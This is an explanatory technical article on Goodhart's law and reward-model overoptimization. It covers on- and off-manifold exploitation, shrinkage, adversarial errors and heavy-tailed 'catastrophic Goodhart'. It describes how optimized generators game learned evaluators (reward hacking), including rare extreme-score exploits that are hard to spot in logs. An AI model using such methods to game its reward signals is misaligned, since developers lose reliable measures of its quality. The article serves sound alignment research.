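# Goodhart variants and on-manifold versus off-manifold reward exploitation

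## What are the four Goodhart variants, and what is a data manifold?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 in an essay on British monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In machine learning, the law applies when developers cannot write down what they want from a system, so they train a second model to estimate it and optimize the system against that estimate.

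There are therefore two models, a generator that produces outputs such as answers or images and an evaluator that scores them. To obtain an evaluator, developers typically show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and train a network, called a reward model, to predict the choice. Its score is the proxy reward, and the quantity the score should track is the gold reward. Nobody can measure the gold reward directly, so experimenters often build a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the stand-in, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller evaluators of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels. When they optimized a generator against the small evaluators, the gold reward rose for a while and then fell, an effect they called overoptimization. The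 models belong to the GPT-3 generation and the numbers are dated, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment as the closest empirical forerunner of its theory.

### Three ways of optimizing against an evaluator

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base generator (the generator before any optimization against the evaluator), scores each of them, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It does not change the generator's parameters, so it can only return something that the base generator could have produced.

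Policy-gradient methods change the generator itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the generator samples responses, the evaluator scores them, and a penalty discourages the generator from drifting away from a reference model. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The optimizer has access only to the evaluator's scores, not its inner workings.

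A pathwise gradient makes them accessible. The developer differentiates the evaluator's score with respect to the output, and the output with respect to the generator's parameters, so every update reflects which small change to the output would raise the score fastest. This is simplest when outputs are continuous, as images are. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes text-to-image methods that include the reward model in the training loss, and reports that they suffer from reward hacking, in which scores increase while people judge the images to be worse. Stopping training early avoids the collapse but doesn't remove its cause.

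The usual yardstick for how far a generator has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base generator. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base generator gives to an output y, and π(y) for the probability after optimization. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero nats means nothing has changed. At one nat, the optimized generator's outputs are on average (geometric mean) about 2.7 times as likely as they were before optimization.

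For years, papers gave the divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with only two outputs, each with probability one half. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, each of which is very improbable, the formula stays close to the true divergence as long as n is not too large. A cruder bound is more useful for studying where outputs land. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, because an output can win only if it is among the n draws.

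KL divergence measures only distance from the base generator. Gao and colleagues warned against using it to compare optimization methods, because changes unrelated to the reward also increase it, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

### The four variants

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave simple models of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In these models, G is the goal and M is the metric, which correspond to the gold reward and the proxy reward. A regulator allows only states of the world in which M is at least some threshold c, and a higher c represents stronger optimization.

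Regressional Goodhart needs no more than an imperfect metric. The model is

M = G + noise,

with normally distributed noise. A state with a high M probably has a high G, and probably also a lucky draw of noise, so that G falls predictably short of what M promised. If goal and noise vary equally and the noise averages zero, an output that scores two points above the average is, in expectation, one point better than average. Selection still pays; it pays less than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as the simplest of the four and also as unavoidable, because any inexact metric produces it.

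Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. The 2018 paper divides it in two. Under model insufficiency, the metric rests on an approximation that was good enough where people gathered their observations. Someone fits a low-degree polynomial, for instance, because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range, and selection then moves to values at which those terms dominate. Here the fault lies in the simplification, and a sufficiently accurate estimator could in principle exist. Under a change in regime, the relationship itself is different elsewhere:

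G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

An analyst may have learned the relationship below a perfectly and still be wrong above it. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design tolerance, so the link between measured speed and damage changes at that point. In the formula as written, the goal still rises with the metric on either side of a, and the jump between the two regimes causes the harm if y is much smaller than x.

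The third variant, causal Goodhart, arises when the regulator intervenes on the metric, or on something connected to it, instead of selecting among existing states, and the intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. The fourth, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second agent with its own goals, who exploits the regulator's reliance on the metric.

A basketball club that recruits by height can illustrate all four variants. MIRI's *New paper*, the 2018 announcement of the classification, uses basketball throughout. The regressional case arises because height helps in basketball but doesn't determine skill. The best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. In the extremal case, a club that extrapolated from ordinary players would have expected Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8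 feet 11 inches, to be superb, but his height came from a pituitary disorder and he needed leg braces to walk. For the causal case, MIRI imagines someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller, which makes height the goal and basketball the proxy. An example that keeps height as the proxy is a club that gives its players platform shoes and measures them again. In the adversarial case, hopeful recruits lie about their height.

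Later authors use the names more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies them to coding agents, calls a failure regressional if the correlation between proxy and objective degrades under optimization pressure, and extremal if optimization beyond some threshold makes the true outcome worse. But a correlation that degrades under pressure would fit the 2018 definition of extremal Goodhart at least as well, and more than one mechanism can make the outcome worse. The original definitions are better for a comparison with data manifolds because they explicitly define the extremal variant in terms of a region of observation and movement out of it.

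### Support, density and the data manifold

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) informally describes the support of a distribution as the "smallest set of probability 1". A sample has no chance of falling outside the support. Density measures how much probability is concentrated around a point, and it can be very low even at points in the support.

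A manifold is a smooth surface of lower dimension inside a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room. According to the manifold hypothesis, many kinds of real data lie on or near such a surface. Images are the standard example. Filling in pixels at random would practically never produce a natural photograph, so photographs must occupy a tiny share of the space of possible images. Slightly deforming a photograph can always give another plausible one, which suggests that the surface is smooth. In studies of common image datasets, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues survey, the estimated number of dimensions along which images vary is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixels.

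The KL divergence of one distribution from another is infinite if the first gives any probability to a region where the second gives none. An image generator that produces images off the base generator's manifold therefore has infinite divergence from the base generator, however far off the manifold those images are, so KL divergence does not distinguish a faint artefact from a ruined picture.

Text, by contrast, consists of discrete symbols, and *Efficient Sampling with Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a manifold is not mathematically well defined in discrete settings. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether a manifold exists instead among the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. On a smooth manifold, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a token grows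 as a fixed power of r, and that power is the manifold's dimension. This gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a statistically significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. All four open models tested (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) failed at some tokens, and their local dimension varied from place to place. The test covers the vectors of single tokens, while an evaluator scores whole texts, and a token can also fail because the surface bends sharply there. Still, Robinson and colleagues prove that a longer context does not reliably smooth out the irregularities.

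Text still has structure. In a topic model, the difficulty of sampling a document depends on the dimension of the topics and hardly on the document's length, according to the same work on discrete diffusion. But "off-manifold" has to mean something different for text than for images. It can mean that an output has very low probability under the reference distribution, or that it combines features that are each common but never occurred together in the data. For example, an evaluator may have seen thousands of answers with numbered citations and thousands about local parking rules, but no parking answer with citations.

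### Off which manifold?

Writers often confuse three sets of data. Natural data are the photographs or human texts on which the generator was originally trained. The base generator's outputs are what it produces after that training, including any faults. The evaluator's training data are the outputs that someone gave a label or a preference.

Natural data and the base generator's outputs coincide only if the generator has learned perfectly. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) define the data manifold as the support of natural data, then use the set of images that the pretrained generator can reach as a working substitute. An update with a normal component, meaning a part that points out of this set, moves outputs off it, and they argue that such drift is a root cause of reward hacking in image generators. They acknowledge, however, that leaving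 the set can be beneficial when the pretrained generator is weak. For example, a poor generator may be unable to draw a hand with five fingers, even though natural photographs include such hands.

Whether the evaluator's score can be trusted depends on the evaluator's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model is trained on one distribution of prompts and responses, the optimized generator induces another, and accuracy on the first does not guarantee accuracy on the second. How much the two distributions differ at the start depends on how the developers collected their labels. Gao and colleagues drew their labelled responses from the generator itself, so the base generator's ordinary outputs resembled the evaluator's training data. If developers instead reuse preferences gathered on an older model, the generator may produce outputs unlike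 any in that data even before optimization, when its KL divergence from the base generator is zero.

The choice of reference set has practical effects. The standard KL penalty keeps the generator close to an earlier version of itself. Data-regularized reinforcement learning instead keeps it close to natural data, using a KL term that compares the data distribution with the generator. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), this prevents the generator from forgetting parts of the data. Neither method measures distance to the labelled examples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* at least sets separate budgets for divergence from the base generator and for preference data, whereas earlier work often took the reward model as given.

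The generator exploits the evaluator when it raises the proxy reward without raising the gold reward. This exploitation is on-manifold if the generator's outputs resemble the evaluator's training data, and off-manifold if they are unlike anything in those data.

### Typical, rare and unsupported outputs

Outputs can resemble the reference distribution to different degrees. Typical outputs fall where the distribution places most of its probability, and a training set of reasonable size contains many like them. Rare but supported outputs are possible under the distribution but unlikely. Unsupported outputs have probability zero.

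The most probable output can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never come up, and the ones that do contain about 60 heads. Similarly, a language model can give high probability to a text that keeps repeating one phrase, even though the text looks like nothing in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repetitive text among the outputs that reward models score highly but people rate poorly. Low density is therefore a useful warning sign for text, but it can miss repetitive outputs like these.

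A two-way split into on- and off-manifold works worst for outputs that are rare but still within the support of the distribution that the labelled examples came from. Gao and colleagues trained most of their evaluators on 90,000 comparisons, or up to 180,000 responses, and ran best-of-n with n as high as 60,000. If the base generator gives a certain odd kind of response once in a million times, whatever the prompt, there is about an 84% chance that none appears among 180,000 independent responses, so the evaluator was most likely never trained on one. Yet with 60,000 draws per prompt, the odd response turns up for roughly 6% of prompts. If the evaluator mistakenly scores it above everything else, best-of-n will return it every time it turns up. Although the response is within the support, the evaluator most likely has no more training data on it than on a response outside.

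The unsupported category is nearly empty for text generators, because a language model assigns some probability to every string unless the sampling procedure excludes low-probability tokens. The category is large for image generators, because almost every point in pixel space lies off the manifold.

### The pairing

Regressional Goodhart pairs naturally with on-manifold exploitation, and extremal Goodhart with off-manifold exploitation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contains an early form of this idea. It relates the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation (estimating a value among known points) and extrapolation (estimating one beyond them). Demski and Garrabrant write that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but that optimizing too hard leads to atypical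 ones, often with little or no warning. They also expect the variants to appear in a rough order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Gao and colleagues came close to the same pairing for reward models when they described failures outside the evaluator's training distribution as an instance of extremal Goodhart.

If the pairing held strictly, a developer could identify the mechanism from where the optimized outputs lie. Among outputs that resemble the training data, the gold reward would fall short of the proxy but keep rising with it. The gold reward would decline only among outputs unlike the training data.

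The definitions themselves give a reason to doubt that extremal Goodhart is the same as off-manifold exploitation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart in terms of extreme values of the proxy, whereas being on or off a manifold depends on location in the space of outputs. In the basketball example the two go together because the proxy, height, is a bodily feature, so an extremely tall person is also an unusual one. A learned evaluator's score depends on many features at once, so an ordinary-looking answer can receive a record score if the evaluator's error is large at that point, and gibberish can receive a mediocre one.

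## What fails while outputs stay within the evaluator's training data?

The expectation that on-manifold exploitation is mild rests on a short calculation. Let X be the gold reward of an output drawn at random from the base generator, Z the evaluator's error on that output, and U = X + Z the proxy reward. Assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero, and that all outputs resemble the evaluator's training data. The calculation gives the gold reward a developer should expect from an output that scores u, written E[X | U = u].

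### Why the gold reward falls short of the score

An output with proxy reward u can have any gold reward x, as long as the error supplies the difference u − x. The density of that combination is proportional to

exp[ −x² / (2 Var(X)) − (u − x)² / (2 Var(Z)) ].

As a function of x this is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives x / Var(X) = (u − x) / Var(Z), and therefore

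E[X | U = u] = u · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction on the right is always below one, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. If Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, so a proxy reward of 3 predicts a gold reward of 2.4. The proxy overstates the gold reward of outputs with that score by 0.6 on average. Their gold rewards vary around 2.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

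The gold reward keeps rising because the fraction in the same formula does not depend on u. Each further point of proxy reward adds 0.8 points of gold reward, whether the score is 3 or 30. In best-of-n, the selected output averages 1.72 in proxy reward and 1.38 in gold reward when n is 10, and 3.62 and 2.90 when n is 1,000. The gap between proxy and gold reward doubles, but the output is much better. With a perfect evaluator, the gold reward at n = 1,000 would average 3.24, so the noise removes about a tenth of the possible improvement.

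Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and the analyst's independent estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With 30 such alternatives, it would be about 2.

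The effect weakens as the alternatives' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) attributes the original figures to a simulation error. When the true values are separated by 1, the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. At a separation of 3, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

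The shrinkage fraction therefore depends on both the evaluator and the outputs being compared. If a prompt is so easy that all the generator's answers are about equally good, with Var(X) = 0.05, while the evaluator's errors are as large as before, the fraction falls from 0.8 to about 0.17, and most of any gain in score comes from the evaluator's errors. The fraction can also fall during training. As the generator stops producing bad answers, the remaining answers differ less in quality, and unless the evaluator's errors shrink at the same rate, each further point of proxy reward brings a smaller gain in gold reward. The gold reward still rises under these assumptions, but the rise may become too small to notice.

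### An error that does not average out

An analyst who distrusts an estimate can commission another one. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 estimates cuts an error variance of 0.25 to 0.01 and lifts the shrinkage fraction from 0.8 to 0.99. A trained reward model offers no such second opinion. Its parameters no longer change, so it gives the same output the same score every time. What the formula treats as noise is a fixed function of the output y,

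Z(y) = proxy(y) − gold(y),

and it looks random only because the generator draws y at random. This is the evaluator's frozen error.

A frozen evaluator makes the same error every time it scores the same text. If it overrates answers that open by praising the question, a policy-gradient method will reinforce that opening at every update for as long as the evaluator stays the same. Noise drawn afresh at each scoring would instead reward the opening sometimes and punish it at other times, and these effects would cancel over many training steps. Networks also tend to score similar texts similarly, so an error on one output usually extends to similar outputs, and the generator can benefit from it without reproducing an exact text.

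An optimizer can also search for a frozen error. The variance of Z describes the error on random draws, so it is little help in estimating the largest error anywhere on the manifold. Suppose an evaluator overrates one output in ten million by 20 points. This adds only 0.00004 to the error variance, too little for a validation set of ordinary size to reveal, but a search that reaches the output gains 20 points. Whether the normal model is reliable therefore depends on whether a well-trained network has such errors among outputs like those in its training data, and on how large they are.

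### Errors on the manifold itself

Experiments published between 2018 and 2022 tested whether such errors exist, using image classifiers and synthetic data. The networks were small by present standards and assigned labels instead of rewards. The experiments are useful because the experimenters knew the correct labels and, in some cases, the exact manifold.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give the clearest example in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify points by sphere. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for mistakes with projected gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases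 the network's loss and then moves the point back to the permitted region, in this case the sphere on which it started. Moving along a sphere cannot change the correct answer, so any change in the network's answer is an error.

The search found errors close to typical points. On average, the nearest error found was 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Because the data are spread evenly over each sphere, the misclassified points are as probable as any others, so a test based on density or distance from the manifold could not have flagged them.

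High dimension accounts for this. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any model trained on these data, the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where p is the accuracy on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. Making errors a hundred thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles their distance from a typical point. In low dimensions the problem seems to disappear: below 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though a failed search does not prove that there were none.

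Training to reduce average loss did not remove these errors and could create them. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. Trained on a million points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million fresh ones, although most of its coefficients lay outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out on a typical point. When they trained the network starting from a perfect solution, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps. But with an unlimited supply of fresh points, the same network learned the perfect solution.

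The theorem does not transfer directly to photographs or text. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of real data therefore permits much safer errors than this network made, so the difference must come from the network or its training.

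Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, applied the search to images. One dataset contained the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, stretched and rotated by known amounts, so the manifold was known. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained generative models to approximate it. They then compared two attacks on classifiers. The regular attack could change any pixel by up to a set amount, while the on-manifold attack could change only the latent variables that generate an image, such as a letter's rotation or boldness. They counted an image as an on-manifold error only if its true label remained the most probable one. Reward models need a similar check because an output with a higher score may simply be better.

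Stutz and colleagues found that the regular attack left the manifold at almost a right angle. Their on-manifold attack produced errors on every dataset, but these were significantly harder to obtain. They argue that these errors are ordinary generalization errors, the kind a large enough test set would contain, and report that training on them improves accuracy on ordinary images.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of a network's weakness such errors explain. They attacked some classifiers that had standard training and others that had adversarial training, in which the developer adds images from the regular attack to the training data. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

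| Dataset and training | No attack | Regular attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |

Neither attack is consistently stronger after standard training, but the on-manifold attack is far stronger on all three datasets after adversarial training, because that training fixed errors off the manifold and left most on-manifold errors in place. When Xiao and colleagues instead trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on on-manifold attacks, its accuracy rose to 26.66% under those attacks but was only 3.21% under the regular attack.

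The two attacks can change an image by different amounts, which weakens the comparison. A small change to a latent variable can alter many pixels, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images can be far from the originals. They therefore ran a second test with changes of equal size in pixel space. For a standard-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, they confined the attack either to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, as a rough stand-in for the manifold, or to the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the directions of most variation and 22% when it used those of least variation. Both tests still rely on approximations of the manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their generative models sometimes produced images that were not strictly on it, such as a malformed A.

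The experiments strongly suggest that a learned evaluator makes some errors even on outputs like those in its training data. A classifier's error only turns a right label into a wrong one, but a reward model's score can be wrong by any amount. The size of the errors determines whether exploiting them does minor or severe harm.

### Heavy-tailed error

Errors of very different shapes can have the same mean. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, in the sense that

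e^(at) · P(Z > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

A normal distribution is light-tailed because its tail shrinks faster than an exponential. A power law such as P(Z > t) = t⁻² is heavy-tailed. When two independent normal quantities have an unusually large sum, both are usually fairly large, whereas with heavy-tailed quantities, one is usually enormous and the other ordinary.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that keeping a generator close to its starting point may not limit its proxy reward. If the proxy reward of the base generator's outputs is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive KL budget ε, there is a generator whose average proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the base generator is below ε.

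The proof constructs the generator by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, and scaling down the rest slightly. These outputs score more than t, so they add about c to the average, however high t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the base generator's total probability for the same outputs. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence falls to zero as t rises. For a normal tail, log(1/q) grows roughly as t²/2, so the divergence increases with t. The result carries over to language models because they build a text one token at a time and the evaluator scores only the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some possible generator.

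A worked example shows how cheap the manoeuvre is. Take an event to which the base generator gives a probability of one in a million, and raise that probability to 1%. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats.

If the error has the tail P(Z > t) = t⁻², one output in a million has an error above 1,000. Raising the probability of these outputs to 1% adds about 20 points to the average proxy reward, because their errors average 2,000. If the error follows a standard normal distribution, one output in a million has an error above 4.75, and raising their probability to 1% adds about 0.05 points.

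In the heavy-tailed case, errors further out in the tail can raise the average score by the same amount with even less divergence. An error above one million has a base probability of one in 10¹². Raising that to one in 100,000 again adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. With a divergence this small, the average of a normally distributed gold reward with variance 1 cannot change by more than about 0.02. The score rises, but the outputs are about as good as they were before optimization. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization has achieved nothing, not that the generator has become worse.

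Such a generator would be difficult to recognise from its outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an informal presentation of the same result, notes that the generator matches the base generator most of the time and very rarely picks an output with an extreme score. In the example with one in 100,000, someone who read 10,000 outputs would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. A reader of that post objected that the extreme scores would first have to appear during training and would stand out in the logs. The reply accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

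The objection also limits the theorem, which proves that a generator exists but not that training will find it. A method that learns only from its own samples will almost never encounter an output with a probability of one in 10¹². Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. With a KL penalty, they consider it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic if the developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. If training can adjust the quality of ordinary answers, the frequency of exploits and the severity of each exploit, then once the average score is already large, it can raise the score more by making the rare exploits more severe and letting ordinary quality decline.

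### The light-tailed counterpart

With light tails, the results are close to those of the shrinkage formula. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base generator, a limit on KL divergence also limits how much the quantity's average can change, and that this change approaches zero as the divergence does. For a standard normal error, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the average by at most 0.4. They also proved that if the gold reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the average gold reward grows without bound as the developer relaxes the KL penalty.

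In the normal case, with a penalty weight of β, the best generator multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). This raises the average gold reward by Var(X)/β and the average error by Var(Z)/β. With variances of 1 and 0.25, gold reward accounts for 0.8 of the total gain at every β, the same fraction as before.

Kwa and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with a simple cut-off, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They found the same contrast under slightly stronger conditions on the tails. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the surviving outputs grows without limit if the error is light-tailed, but returns to the base generator's average if the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the gold reward. For a standard normal gold reward and an error with tail t⁻², the surviving outputs have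 an average gold reward of about 0.8 at a threshold of 3, 0.2 at 10, and 0.02 at 100.

The gold reward in this example rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But the relationship between proxy and gold is the same everywhere, and the base generator could have produced every surviving output. A rise and fall in gold reward therefore doesn't prove that the outputs have left the evaluator's training data.

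### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

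Sampling reveals little about extremes, so the paper also used a gradient-based attack to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so the model would almost never write it. A generator that used this text 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not match its own inputs.) In the theorem, by contrast, a small divergence produces a large gain.

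The result is reassuring for these two models and for errors as common as one in several thousand. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to characterise a one-in-a-million event, and the attack covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The models are also old, and later evaluators score longer and more varied outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* considers heavy tails more likely where the reward depends on outcomes in the world. Financial returns are a standard example, and agents that exploit faults in a physics simulation sometimes reach values thousands of times larger than normal.

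Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. If such errors are independent of quality, optimization should keep improving quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, and the outputs with the largest errors are also worse than average. They mention heavier tails in the earlier reward models as an alternative.

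### When the error depends on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, and relaxing it slightly can destroy the good result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the gold reward is standard normal. The evaluator scores outputs exactly right when their gold reward is above 1 or below −1. On the mediocre outputs in between, it makes unbiased, normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. This evaluator is more accurate than one that makes such errors everywhere, and its errors are still light-tailed. But almost every very high score now belongs to a mediocre output with a large positive error, because the evaluator never overrates excellent outputs. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average gold reward of the selected outputs tends to 1, because outputs near the top of the mediocre band need smaller errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as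 0, but with either limit the improvement stops, whereas with errors of the same size everywhere it would continue indefinitely.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how well the proxy tracks the gold reward among the top-scoring candidates. When the gold reward and the proxy's error are normally distributed, the correlation declines towards zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. If their variances are 1 and 0.25, the correlation is 0.89 over all outputs and about 0.46 among the top one in a thousand. Those top outputs have an average gold reward of about 3.0, so the gold reward can improve steadily while the correlation falls.

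If the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, the correlation between score and goal value can become negative among top candidates. Candidates with lower goal values need larger errors to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further it tends to overshoot. For example, if the density of the error falls as x⁻³·⁵ and the threshold is 10, qualifying candidates with a goal value of 0 have an average score of about 16.7, while those with a goal value of 1 average 16.

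El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from such cases: selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction is smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. Best-of-1,000 corresponds roughly to selecting the top 0.1%, which requires about 0.9999995. No learned evaluator of open-ended text is likely to come near that. But the rule is too strict for many situations. In the normal case selection never becomes counterproductive, and when the goal also has a power-law tail, it may do so only under much stronger selection. In one of their examples the rule gives a limit of one in 256, but the correlation turns negative only at about one in four million.

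In their worst case, the evaluator's error is not independent of quality. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the problem. Only the tail differs, with its power-law exponent falling from 5 for the best outputs towards 4 for the worst. As selection gets stronger, this small difference dominates, and the expected goal value tends to minus infinity.

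Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, redefined the terms by what happens to the goal. They call Goodhart's law benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal approaches its minimum. The 2024 paper had used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so the same case can have different names in the two papers.

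| Gold reward and error | Gold reward under strong selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal; independent normal error | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded; independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded; independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the base average | Strong | Weak |
| Unbounded below; heavier error tails on worse outputs | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

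The 2025 paper also shows that dependence matters less when everything is normal. Let c be the covariance between gold reward and error. The expected gold reward above a high threshold m is then approximately

m · (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

When c = 0, this reduces to the shrinkage formula. If the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, a covariance of 0.25 lowers the fraction from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94. The fraction can turn negative if the error varies more than the gold reward and is strongly negatively correlated with it. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with the gold reward from the start, which an ordinary validation test would reveal.

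There is no such warning when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse an exponentially distributed goal where the largest errors occur at the goal's lowest values. As the threshold rises, the expected goal tends to zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is somewhat lighter. If the density of the error falls as x⁻³, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and if it falls as x⁻⁴, to an eighth. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which outputs have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

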